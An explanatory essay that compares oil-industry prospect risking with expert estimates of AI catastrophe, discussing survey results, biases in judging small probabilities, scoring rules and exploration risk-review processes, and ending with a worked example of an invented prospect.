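# Lessons from oil prospect risking for estimating small probabilities of AI catastrophe

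## Estimating an oil discovery and estimating an AI catastrophe

Before drilling, oil and gas companies ask their geologists to estimate how likely an underground target is to hold petroleum, a practice called prospect risking. They have done this for decades, and drilling lets them compare the estimates with the results. Researchers and forecasters who study artificial intelligence (AI) are now asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, which may mean anything from a million deaths to human extinction. Nobody can check these estimates the same way, because no such catastrophe has happened and one may be far less likely than an oil discovery. People disagree about how much of the oil industry's experience applies to AI. Some think a controlled estimating process makes small probabilities reliable, while others would give more weight to experts with a measured record of accuracy. Sceptics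 think no method can calibrate a probability for an unprecedented event.

### A well as a bet

A prospect is an undrilled underground target that may hold oil or gas. Geologists assess it using seismic images, nearby wells and what they know of the region's rocks, but only drilling settles whether petroleum is there. Either petroleum flows into the well, or the company has paid for a dry hole. How much petroleum there is and whether it is worth producing are estimated separately.

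The chance of success, abbreviated Pg (for "geological probability"), is the probability that a prospect will meet the company's definition of a discovery. Geologists estimate it before drilling by combining their judgements about several conditions in the rock. In *Great Expectations*, the exploration geologist Szilágyi (2013) puts the normal range for wells on new prospects at 20% to 50%, so a dry hole is usually the more likely result.

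Pg matters because companies rank wells by expected value. Suppose a discovery would be worth $400 million and a dry hole would lose $50 million. At a Pg of 20%, the well is worth 0.2 × 400 − 0.8 × 50 = $40 million on average. If geologists instead estimated Pg at 10%, the well would be expected to lose $5 million.

A "small" probability in exploration is therefore about 10%. Some estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are much lower. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in past tournaments) gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025). A company drilling 10% prospects expects one discovery in ten wells. At 0.38%, it would expect one in about 260, which would rarely pay for the dry holes, so the oil record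 contains very little data on probabilities that low.

### What counts as success

A Pg can't be interpreted until the company says what it will count as a discovery. Under the more common definition, a discovery is any volume of petroleum that flows freely and sustainably into the well. Exxon developed a stricter definition, which requires a minimum volume that the company sets in advance. This is commonly between 1 million and 10 million barrels of oil equivalent (a unit that puts oil and gas on one scale), which is usually still too little to make money. Szilágyi's definition is stricter still, counting a well as successful only if the petroleum can move and the best estimate of its volume looks commercially recoverable. He warns that two companies can announce the same 65% success rate and mean very different things by it.

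If four of ten wells find flowing oil, three find more than the minimum volume and one finds a field worth developing, the success rate is 40%, 30% or 10%, depending on how success is defined. A geologist who gave every prospect a 30% chance was too cautious if the rate is 40%, exactly right if it is 30%, and three times too optimistic if it is 10%. If the company didn't choose a definition before the results came in, the geologist could pick the most flattering one.

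Anyone quoting a Pg also has to say whether it applies to a single target or to the whole well. If a well passes through two independent targets, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%.

Estimates of AI catastrophe also depend on definitions, which vary much more than they do for oil. Extinction means everybody dies. The 2022 tournament also used a lower threshold, the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. Other people worry about a permanent loss of control, in which humans might survive but could no longer direct events. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Nobody could score that claim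 without putting numbers on "meaningful" and "very near term". The loosest of these definitions comes from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), whose respondents saw about a one in three chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity, a category that includes many outcomes short of extinction.

An oil estimate also has a built-in deadline, because it is tested when the drill reaches the target. An AI estimate needs a stated date, which can be misreported when others repeat the estimate. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, an article attacking such figures, quotes him correctly but a few lines later describes the claim as a greater than 10%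 chance by 2030. That cuts the period by more than half and makes the same 10% much more alarming.

### Grading a probability

A single well cannot prove an estimate wrong. If a prospect with a 25% chance of success turns out dry, Szilágyi says the company was unlucky, and if it succeeds, the company was lucky. He also attributes two discoveries in three such wells to luck, which is plausible, since three independent wells would produce two or more discoveries about 16% of the time.

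Estimates can be tested over many prospects. Suppose a geologist gives each of ten prospects a 20% chance, and the company drills all ten and makes two discoveries. The stated probability matches the frequency, which forecasters call calibration. But ten wells are weak evidence. Even if 20% is right for every prospect, the company would make exactly two discoveries only about 30% of the time. It would make none about 11% of the time, so ten dry holes would not show that the geologist was wrong. Five or more discoveries would be a better reason to doubt the estimates, since that should happen only about 3% of the time.

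The geologist's estimates in this example were well calibrated but didn't help in choosing where to drill, because all ten were the same. A second geologist might have given five of the prospects a 35% chance and the other five 5%. The average estimate would again be 20%. But if both discoveries came from the first five, this geologist would have given the successful wells higher probabilities than most of the failed ones. Forecasters call this ability discrimination.

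A scoring rule puts a grade on the whole set. The best-known one, the Brier score, takes the gap between each probability and the outcome (1 for a discovery, 0 for a dry hole), squares it, and averages the squares. Lower is better:

- first geologist: (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.16
- second geologist: (2 × 0.65² + 3 × 0.35² + 5 × 0.05²) / 10 = 0.12

Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. The rule also gives a geologist no reason to overstate or understate the chance. If a geologist believes the chance is p and states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p.

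The 20% might have come from earlier drilling in the same basin, where companies had drilled 50 wells and made ten discoveries. Those 50 wells are the reference class, the set of past cases that the geologist treats as similar, and 20% is the base rate, the frequency of the outcome within that set. If the geologist had counted only the ten wells that tested the same type of rock, and four of those had succeeded, the base rate would have been 40%. The choice of reference class is a judgement, and it often affects the estimate more than any other judgement does.

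No such set exists for human extinction. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, distinguish the frequentist view, that a probability is an objective fact about how often something has happened, from the Bayesian view, that it is a subjective judgement which a person revises as evidence arrives. Extinction has no frequency, they point out, and almost everyone who studies existential risk accepts the Bayesian view. A Pg is also a subjective judgement, about one place that nobody has drilled, but geologists eventually make a few hundred such judgements and can compare them with how often drilling succeeded.

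### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known series of surveys on the question, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. Each respondent received one of three differently worded questions about extinction, chosen at random. Nearly all of them also divided 100% probability among possible long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task, assuming such machines will exist.

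| Outcome in the question | Horizon | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | none | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | none | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
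| "Extremely bad" long-run effect, with human extinction as the example | none | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The median in the second row is double the median in the first, though it should be no higher. Losing control of AI is one way in which AI advances could end in extinction, so the second question describes a narrower event than the first. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the gap comes from a difference in views between the two groups, and the 2022 round produced the same two medians.

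The doubling of the median overstates the difference, though. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as more than half of them answer 10% or more. Here that share went from 47% to 51%. The means are a better guide, and they differ by 3.2 percentage points, around 2.7 standard errors. The wording therefore had a real effect of moderate size, in the wrong direction.

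It is also unclear what the respondents had in mind. In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts says it does not know how much of the probability is for literal extinction and how much is for disempowerment, and it cites some evidence that the extinction share is low. Readers easily miss this distinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, reports the 14.4% in the third row as a mean "extinction risk". This is the same mistake as reporting the chance of any flowing oil as the chance of a commercial field.

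AI Impacts has a decent reply to the common complaint that worried people are more likely to fill in such surveys. The invitation did not mention risk, and the median answer was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This makes it more credible that AI researchers in general would have said roughly 5% in October 2023, but it is not evidence about whether 5% is right.

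The respondents also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined the 1,321 answers behind the first row and found that the middle 90% run from 0% to 70%. The standard deviation is 23 percentage points, more than four times the median. If ten geologists gave estimates that far apart for one prospect, the company would have them check whether they were assessing the same thing.

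Agreement would not prove much either. Kauk asked 241 AI language models the same question and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models probably repeat what is in their training data, including published expert polls, so their narrow range is not evidence of accuracy.

Other groups give very different estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to a self-selected audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, and the median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% band. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists figures from prominent individuals that range from under 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), but warns that people define "doom" differently.

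All the AI Impacts figures are now three years old. The group ran its fourth round in 2024, and in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". In November 2026, Kauk used the 2023 answers as the human benchmark.

### The 2026 Delphi study

The largest recent exercise used a lower threshold for catastrophe and a much earlier end date. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons after each round and may revise their own. The exercise covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those within their expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm up to September 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example,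 more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to society, such as the global collapse of democracy.

The experts give 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies carry on as they are. The highest figure, 21.5%, went to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, followed by AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. These figures are means, and the AI Impacts results show that a mean can be three times the median when a minority gives very high answers, so the 21.5% is not directly comparable with the 5% above.

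The study gives a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around its top figure. That interval reflects uncertainty about the average, and individual experts' estimates varied much more widely. About 120 of the experts claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. If most of them rated the risk, the interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 points, about the same as among the AI researchers of 2023. Saeri and colleagues also report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

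The estimates depended a good deal on the threshold, much as a prospect's chance of success depends on the minimum volume that counts as a discovery. An early draft set the financial threshold at $10 billion. The researchers raised it after pilot testers objected that it was too low. Some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, so under the draft definition a "catastrophe" would have been under way before the first round. The thresholds within the top level are not equivalent either. An expert who pictured $100 billion in losses from cybercrime and one who pictured a million deaths were answering under the same heading.

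Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 24 figures into one chance that something goes catastrophically wrong. They never asked for the joint probability, and the outcomes are probably correlated, so the multiplication that gave 36% for the two independent targets in a single well does not apply.

The experts also gave estimates for a second scenario, in which governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions. The figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%. Oil exploration has no equivalent. A geologist's estimate does not affect whether the rock contains petroleum, whereas a high estimate of AI risk may lead people to take precautions that reduce the risk, making the estimate too high. Rowe and Beard note that this difficulty affects every assessment of catastrophic risk.

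Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments using a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. Their panel's top figure is at least 60 times as high. The panel's lower threshold must explain part of that gap. The choice of people may explain another part, since the panel consisted of AI risk specialists with no tested record as forecasters. Because the two groups also answered different questions, the two effects cannot be separated.

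## Why experts misjudge small probabilities

Part of a sixtyfold gap between two panels' estimates can come from errors in how people estimate small probabilities, rather than from disagreement about AI. Psychologists and petroleum engineers have identified several such errors. Oil companies mostly encounter them at probabilities between 10% and 50%, where being wrong by a few percentage points is costly but bearable. Below 1%, an error of a few points can be several times larger than the probability itself.

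### Noise near zero

If the correct probability is 1%, an estimate can be at most one percentage point too low but up to 99 points too high. Random errors therefore don't cancel out in the average. If half of a panel answers ten times too high (10%) and the other half ten times too low (0.1%), the mean is about 5%.

A few careless answers have a similar effect. Suppose one respondent in twenty misreads the question and picks a number between 0 and 100 at random. If everyone else puts a prospect at 20%, the mean is about 21.5%, which would rarely change a drilling decision. If everyone else puts AI extinction at the superforecasters' 0.38%, the mean is about 2.9%, more than seven times as high.

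Taking the median limits the effect of a careless minority, but it doesn't help if most people avoid very small numbers. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes an "end-of-scale effect", in which estimates of very unlikely events scatter mostly towards 50% because there is hardly any room between them and zero. People then overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones, and this bias can remain when researchers pool a group's answers.

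The same noise can also look like the opposite error. Psychologists had found people too cautious in one type of experiment and too confident in another. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* that random error can produce both results, depending on how the researcher sorts the answers.

Suppose half of an oil company's prospects have a true chance of success of 10% and half have a true chance of 30%, and its geologist can tell which is which four times out of five. The geologist's estimates for the true 10% prospects average 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14%, which is too high. But a fifth of the prospects the geologist labels 10% are really 30% prospects, so that group succeeds 14% of the time and the label looks too low.

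Drilling shows whether a prospect succeeds but not what its true chance was, so a company can only sort its prospects by their estimated chance. When it reviews past wells, it may find that prospects rated at 10% succeeded more often than that, even though random error had raised the average estimate for the prospects with the lowest true chances. Random error probably explains only part of what psychologists observe, but anyone who claims that people "overestimate" or "underestimate" small probabilities has to specify how the answers were sorted.

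### The categories on the form

When a survey asks people to spread 100% over a list of outcomes, the way the list divides those outcomes can affect their answers. The decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argued in 2005 that people start by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little. A geologist dividing 100% between "discovery" and "dry hole" would start at 50% for a discovery. If the form listed "oil", "gas" and "dry hole" for the same prospect, the geologist would start at 67% for finding petroleum.

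Many central bank surveys ask people to assign probabilities to preset ranges of inflation. Becker, Duersch and Eife ran experiments on such questions and found that the details of the response scale affected the probabilities people stated.

The 2026 Delphi study used this kind of form. An equal split among its five levels of harm would put 20% on "catastrophic", close to the study's highest average of 21.5%. This may well be a coincidence, since six of the 24 risks averaged below 10% and the experts clearly did not just split the points evenly. But an expert who privately thought 1% was right, and moved only three-quarters of the way from 20% towards it, would have written almost 6%. The form also gave the experts no reason to think about numbers like 0.1%.

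The AI Impacts survey allows a rough comparison. Respondents gave a mean probability of 9% to the worst of five long-run effects, and 16.2% when a direct question left only two possible outcomes. The higher mean fits Fox and Clemen's argument, but the direct question also described a different event, and the median was 5% for both questions.

The detail in a description also affects estimates. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed "support theory", which holds that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. A description that lists several ways something could happen brings more reasons to mind, so people judge it more likely. "Extinction caused by AI" covers everything in "extinction caused by an AI-designed virus, an AI-run war or a gradual loss of control", yet people may find the longer version more likely. AI researchers gave higher answers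 when the question mentioned losing control, which fits this pattern.

Detail can raise or lower the estimate of a bad outcome, depending on what the analyst describes. A geologist who lists five ways a prospect could fail will probably lower their estimate of its chance of success. Someone who lists five safeguards against an AI catastrophe will probably lower their estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The error is to give too much weight to whatever is described at length and too little to anything left under "other".

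### Description and experience

People also treat a rare event differently depending on how they learned about it. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues reported in 2004 that people who read a description of the odds choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they are, while people who learn by watching outcomes choose as if rare outcomes were less likely. Part of the reason is that someone who watches 50 trials of a 1% event has a 61% chance of never seeing it happen.

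Disasters complicate this because they are extreme as well as rare. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues report in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* that people learning from experience typically underestimate rare outcomes but overestimate extreme ones. Both tendencies apply to a rare catastrophe, so we can't predict from its rarity alone whether people will underestimate or overestimate it.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students judged whether white blood cells in images were cancerous "blast" cells. The students practised with feedback and knew the proportion of blast cells in each block of images. When that proportion was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the blast cells. As the proportion rose, they missed a smaller share but raised more false alarms.

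Some of this caution makes sense. If only one cell in ten is cancerous, an unclear image probably shows a healthy cell, and a person who wants to be right as often as possible should call it healthy. But a hospital that cares more about missed cancers than false alarms would not want unclear images called healthy.

The researchers also drew seven answers at random for each image and took the majority verdict. A majority is normally more accurate than one person, but at 10% prevalence it missed more blast cells than the average individual did. If each person recognises a blast cell with probability p, and the judgements are independent, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At p = 48.9% this is 48.4%, and it keeps falling as the group grows. Pooling removes errors that differ from person to person but strengthens an error that most people share.

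Epping and colleagues then tried to fix the problem on DiagnosUs, a platform where members of the public label medical images in contests. Blast cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. Some participants got feedback on a separate set of images that was also 20% blast cells, while others got feedback on a set that was 50% blast cells. The balanced feedback reduced misses, and so did asking for a probability instead of a yes or no.

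The averaged probabilities were still too low for the rare cells, so the researchers recalibrated them. They used the images with known answers to fit a straight line relating stated to correct probabilities on a log-odds scale (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't). They then applied this correction to the remaining images, which improved the error rates and the calibration.

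Geologists get this kind of feedback from drilling, although one who has worked only in a poor basin may come to expect every prospect to be a dry hole. People who assess the risk of AI catastrophe have only descriptions of such an event and their experience of AI without one. Reading detailed accounts of how AI could kill everyone may lead them to overweight the possibility, while using AI every day for years without serious harm may lead them to underweight it. These effects could explain some of the disagreement between AI risk specialists and other forecasters, though an experiment with blood cells cannot show how much.

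### Percentages and odds

Changing the answer format produced the largest effect in this field. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, also put its questions to 912 college graduates from the general public. When they answered in percentages, their medians were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both fell between the superforecasters' and experts' medians, which were 1% and 6% for extinction from any cause.

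The institute then went back to people from the same sample with a new form that listed about ten events with known probabilities, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X".

| Question (by 2100) | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
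|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, offered an explanation for the result in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said that people who choose a low number often don't distinguish between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He mentioned Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI causing extinction and then put the chance at about 15%, a chance of success at which an oil company might well drill a prospect.

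The "1 in X" answers are not necessarily better. The institute later repeated the exercise without the lowest examples, and several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger said these people might be badly calibrated, or might be using the bottom of the list to mean "very unlikely". Either way, 1 in 30 million is not a careful estimate. At that figure, AI extinction would be a hundred times less likely than the lightning death on the same form.

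The experiment also changed two things at once, so it can't show whether the odds format or the examples changed people's estimates. Readers made this point in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). One suggested showing one group the same rare events as percentages, and another group "1 in X" odds with more common examples, such as a 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. That would separate the two effects.

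Experts and superforecasters might respond less strongly. An employee of the institute commented that most of the experts had already formed considered views, and that superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. This is plausible, but the institute had not tried the second format on either group when Rodriguez and Harris published the interview in September 2024. The format changed the public's answer by a factor of 600,000. Even a factor a thousandth as large would lower the superforecasters' estimate from 0.38% to about 1 in 160,000.

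Karger proposes asking people about small probabilities that researchers already know, such as the chance of being killed by lightning or a falling fridge, to see which format produces the most accurate answers. His colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on low and middling probabilities. After a few hundred participants, some formats were doing better than others, but Karger was not sure the result would hold.

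Doctors have had trouble with several of the usual methods for eliciting probabilities. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project in which researchers needed several thousand probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus. The specialists felt uncomfortable marking probabilities on a line labelled 0, 0.5 and 1, and tended to space their marks to look neat. When asked to picture a hundred patients with the right characteristics, they couldn't, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. Asking which of several lotteries they would prefer took too long, and the situations were hard to imagine. The same specialists gave many probabilities in little time when the researchers used a new scale marked with both words and numbers.

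### Ranges that are too narrow

In 1976 the petroleum engineer E. C. Capen published *The Difficulty of Assessing Uncertainty*, which became the oil industry's standard reference on overconfidence. Capen blamed the industry's huge cost overruns and low returns on an almost universal habit of underestimating uncertainty. He is also known for a quiz that asks people to answer each question with a range instead of a single number. If someone gives ten ranges and is 90% sure of each, about nine should contain the true answer.

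People who give ranges they are 90% sure of almost never capture the true answer 90% of the time. Messy Matters' *Yes, You Are (Maybe) Overconfident* reports a ten-question quiz that blog readers took for fun, with 218 usable entries. If everyone had been well calibrated, about 35% would have captured all ten answers, and fewer than one person in 500 would have captured five or fewer. In fact, nobody captured all ten, and 76% captured five or fewer.

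People also do poorly with less demanding ranges. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) cites an experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, who asked people for ranges that had an even chance of containing the truth. Twice as many true values fell outside the ranges as inside. Alpert and Raiffa warned that telling everyone to widen their ranges was not enough, because the size of the error varied a lot between questions and between people.

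A range that is too narrow makes extreme outcomes look too unlikely. Suppose a geologist's best estimate for a field is 50 million barrels, with a 90% range of 20 to 80 million. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance of more than 100 million barrels is about 0.3%. If the best estimate is right but the range should have been twice as wide, the chance is 8.5%, about 28 times as high.

Official safety figures have also understated small risks. Plous writes in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* that NASA put the risk of a catastrophic shuttle failure at 1 in 100,000 launches before Challenger exploded on the programme's twenty-fifth mission. At that risk, the chance of losing a shuttle in 25 launches would have been about 1 in 4,000. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, a rate almost 1,500 times the official figure. Plous also quotes a Ukrainian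 minister who said, two months before the Chernobyl accident, that the odds of a meltdown were one in 10,000 years.

Both examples are famous because the disasters happened. People rarely write about a 1 in 100,000 estimate for something that then works for decades, so these examples can't show how often official figures are too low.

Overconfidence can also make a probability too high, when people are too sure that an event will happen. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. He found them overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, tending to believe things that were not true. Security officials have strong reasons to get such judgements right, so this is decent evidence that professional stakes alone don't prevent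 overconfidence.

Overconfidence can make estimates of AI catastrophe too high or too low. Someone with one detailed theory of how AI will kill everyone may trust it too much and say 90%, while someone with one detailed theory of why that can't happen may say 0.0001%, which doesn't leave enough room for the theory to be wrong.

### What people gain from the number

The geologist who assesses a prospect usually wants to see it drilled. The well in the earlier example, with $400 million to win and $50 million to lose, breaks even if the chance of success is 11.1%. A geologist who privately puts the chance at 10% needs to add little more than one percentage point to make the well look profitable. Nobody could detect a change that small from the result of one well.

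In the 2015 JPT article *Industry Needs Re-Education in Uncertainty Assessment*, the petroleum engineer Duane McVay thinks incentives are the main reason the industry stayed overconfident for decades after Capen. Optimistic figures help people win bids, secure budgets and get projects approved. By the time a project disappoints, its forecasters have often moved to another job, and companies tend to blame "unforeseen circumstances".

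McVay separates overconfidence, which makes ranges too narrow, from directional bias, which shifts the whole range up or down. In a simulation he and a colleague published in 2014, typical amounts of both left a company's projects worth 30% to 35% less than it had expected. But he opposes judging people on single projects, because analysts would then protect themselves with pessimistic figures and the company would miss good opportunities.

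The motives around AI are less uniform. A high estimate can help a safety organisation raise money or make a developer's product sound powerful. A low estimate can help a company resist regulation. Researchers on either side may also have built their reputations on views they would be embarrassed to give up. These motives are reasons to be careful with the numbers, but we can't tell from a person's motive alone how far it moved their estimate.

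Motives may influence forecasts more when the questions concern the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with payments for persuasive arguments, and barely changed each other's minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the moment that could prove them wrong is far away. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run. But someone who sincerely expected the danger to arrive with more powerful systems would make the same forecasts, so the pattern doesn't show whether motives shaped them.

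Expert estimates also depend on who takes part. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority, while only 9% of the superforecasters had. The experts who finished may have been more open than their colleagues to arguments about existential risk.

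Ordinary scoring, by contrast, gives forecasters a reason to understate the risk of human extinction, because nobody can collect a prize for predicting it correctly. A forecaster who cares only about the prize should answer 0%, since that is the best answer in every future where the prize exists. Scoring rules that reward honest forecasts about oil wells therefore don't reward honest forecasts about extinction.

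### The highest of many estimates

Some disappointment comes from selection and would occur even if nobody had a bias or a motive to overestimate. Oil companies noticed this at auctions for offshore drilling rights. In 1971, Capen and two colleagues at Atlantic Richfield wrote that the winner tends to be the company that most overestimated the tract's value.

Suppose a tract is worth $100 million and five companies estimate its value. The estimates are unbiased, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of $30 million. The highest of the five will average about $135 million, so if each company bids its estimate, the winner will overpay by about $35 million on average. With ten companies, the highest estimate averages about $146 million, so a sensible bidder should discount its estimate more heavily as the number of rivals grows.

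The optimizer's curse is a general version of the winner's curse that occurs even without rival bidders. It affects anyone who ranks uncertain estimates and acts on the best ones. Suppose a company has 20 prospects that each have a true 20% chance of success, and its estimates are typically off by about five percentage points in either direction. If it drills the five that look best, their average estimate will be about 26%, so the company will expect 1.3 discoveries but get one on average. Its geologists could be unbiased across all 20 prospects and still look optimistic on the five drilled.

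Part of the optimism that McVay criticises may therefore be an effect of selection. The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average, which people who neglect base rates fail to do. If the prospects' true chances of success vary as much as the errors in the estimates, a geologist should move each estimate halfway, so that a 30% estimate in a basin with an average success rate of 20% becomes 25%.

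The problem is worse for lists of existential risks, because the estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Imagine ten threats, each with a true chance of 1 in 10,000 of causing extinction this century. If about two-thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of ten of the truth, the highest will typically be about 30 times too high, at 0.3%. If two-thirds fall only within a factor of 100, the highest will typically be about 1,000 times too high, at 10%. That threat would look much more serious than the other nine, even though it was no more dangerous.

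That calculation assumes the threats are equally dangerous. If one is a thousand times worse than the others, it will usually rank first because of that difference rather than because of error, and the curse will be small. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, but in the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Someone whose estimates are all ten times too high will still rank the threats correctly.

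Averaging many people's answers also reduces the curse. The top figure in the 2026 Delphi study was the highest of 24, but each figure was an average over many experts, and the top one had a standard error of about 2.4 points. Even if all 24 risks had been equally likely to end in catastrophe, chance alone would have put the highest figure only about five points above the average of the rest. So selection can explain at most a small part of that 21.5%. This calculation doesn't account for errors the experts had in common.

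### Why one correction doesn't work

Random noise, the percentage format, ranking, vivid descriptions of the event and the wish to see a well drilled tend to make estimates of small probabilities too high. Long experience without the event, ranges that are too narrow and the wish to get a launch approved tend to make them too low. Detail and overconfidence can push them in either direction.

Correcting for one of these errors can make another worse. Because group averages are too close to 50%, forecasters often move them towards 0% or 100%, for example by multiplying the log-odds by 1.5. This turns 5% into 1.2%, which is more accurate if noise had inflated the 5%. The same correction turns NASA's 1 in 100,000 into about 1 in 32 million, but the shuttle's record was closer to 1 in 70. The blood-cell researchers knew which way to adjust because they had images with known answers, and oil companies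 can find out by drilling. For AI extinction, an analyst would have to decide which error was larger without a check like these.

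## The exploration view: a controlled process makes estimates reliable

Oil companies never found one correction that fixes all these errors. Starting mostly in the 1990s, many of them stopped relying on geologists to notice their own mistakes and adopted a process for making and checking estimates. They trained their staff to detect bias, gave everyone the same software, set up "risk teams" to review prospects before drilling, and compared forecasts with results afterwards. Peter Rose, a petroleum geologist who taught the method to much of the industry, described it in a 2014 guest post on a climate science blog.

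One reason to make this an organisation's job is that, as Bond (2024) argues in *Bias and Uncertainty*, being aware of a bias does not by itself reduce its influence. He cites an experiment by Welsh, Bratvold and Begg in which 187 people with an average of 13 years in the industry estimated the world's proved oil reserves. Those who first saw a figure of 574 billion barrels gave a mean estimate of 682 billion, while those who first saw 1,722 billion gave a mean of 1,932 billion.

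A single geologist also drills too few wells to detect their own bias. But if a company pools 300 estimates that each give a 30% chance of success when the right figure is 20%, it will expect 90 discoveries and get about 60, a shortfall that chance alone would almost never produce.

Much of the published advice comes from people who sell it. Bond, Citron and Weaver, who wrote the fullest account of how to run the process, *Recommended practices in exploration assurance* (2022), all work for Rose & Associates, a consulting firm that Rose founded in 1998. In a history of the field for AAPG Explorer, the magazine of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists, Rose put the profits from the firm's software at around $30 million. He sold his last share in 2005. Staff at Chevron, BHP and Amoco have described similar processes, so the idea doesn't come only from consultants, but most of the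 people who describe it have a stake in it.

### One prospect, from map to dry hole

Thimble is an invented prospect, an arch of buried sandstone that a company has spotted on seismic images. The team first writes down what will count as a discovery. It chooses the more common definition, which is any volume of flowing petroleum.

The team then lists the geological conditions that must all hold. Companies use from four to 19, most often five to seven, according to *Turning dry holes from disasters to exploration wisdom*, a guide to reviewing failed wells. Rose uses five. The table shows the team's estimate for each condition as the work goes on.

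| Condition | What has to be true | First estimate | After new study | After group discussion | After outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source rock | Rock rich in organic matter got hot enough to produce petroleum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Migration | Petroleum could travel from there to the prospect | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Reservoir | Porous rock is there to hold it | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
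| Trap | The layers form a sealed container | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Preservation | Nothing has since destroyed the petroleum or let it out | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Pg | All five hold | 20% | 28% | 24% | 29% |

If the conditions are independent, Pg is their product, 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20. An AAPG Explorer column on estimating says most experienced evaluators get better results this way than by guessing Pg directly, though this is professional opinion rather than a test result. The column also suggests asking "What can hurt us here?" about each condition and estimating the chance that it fails, which counters the natural wish to promote a prospect.

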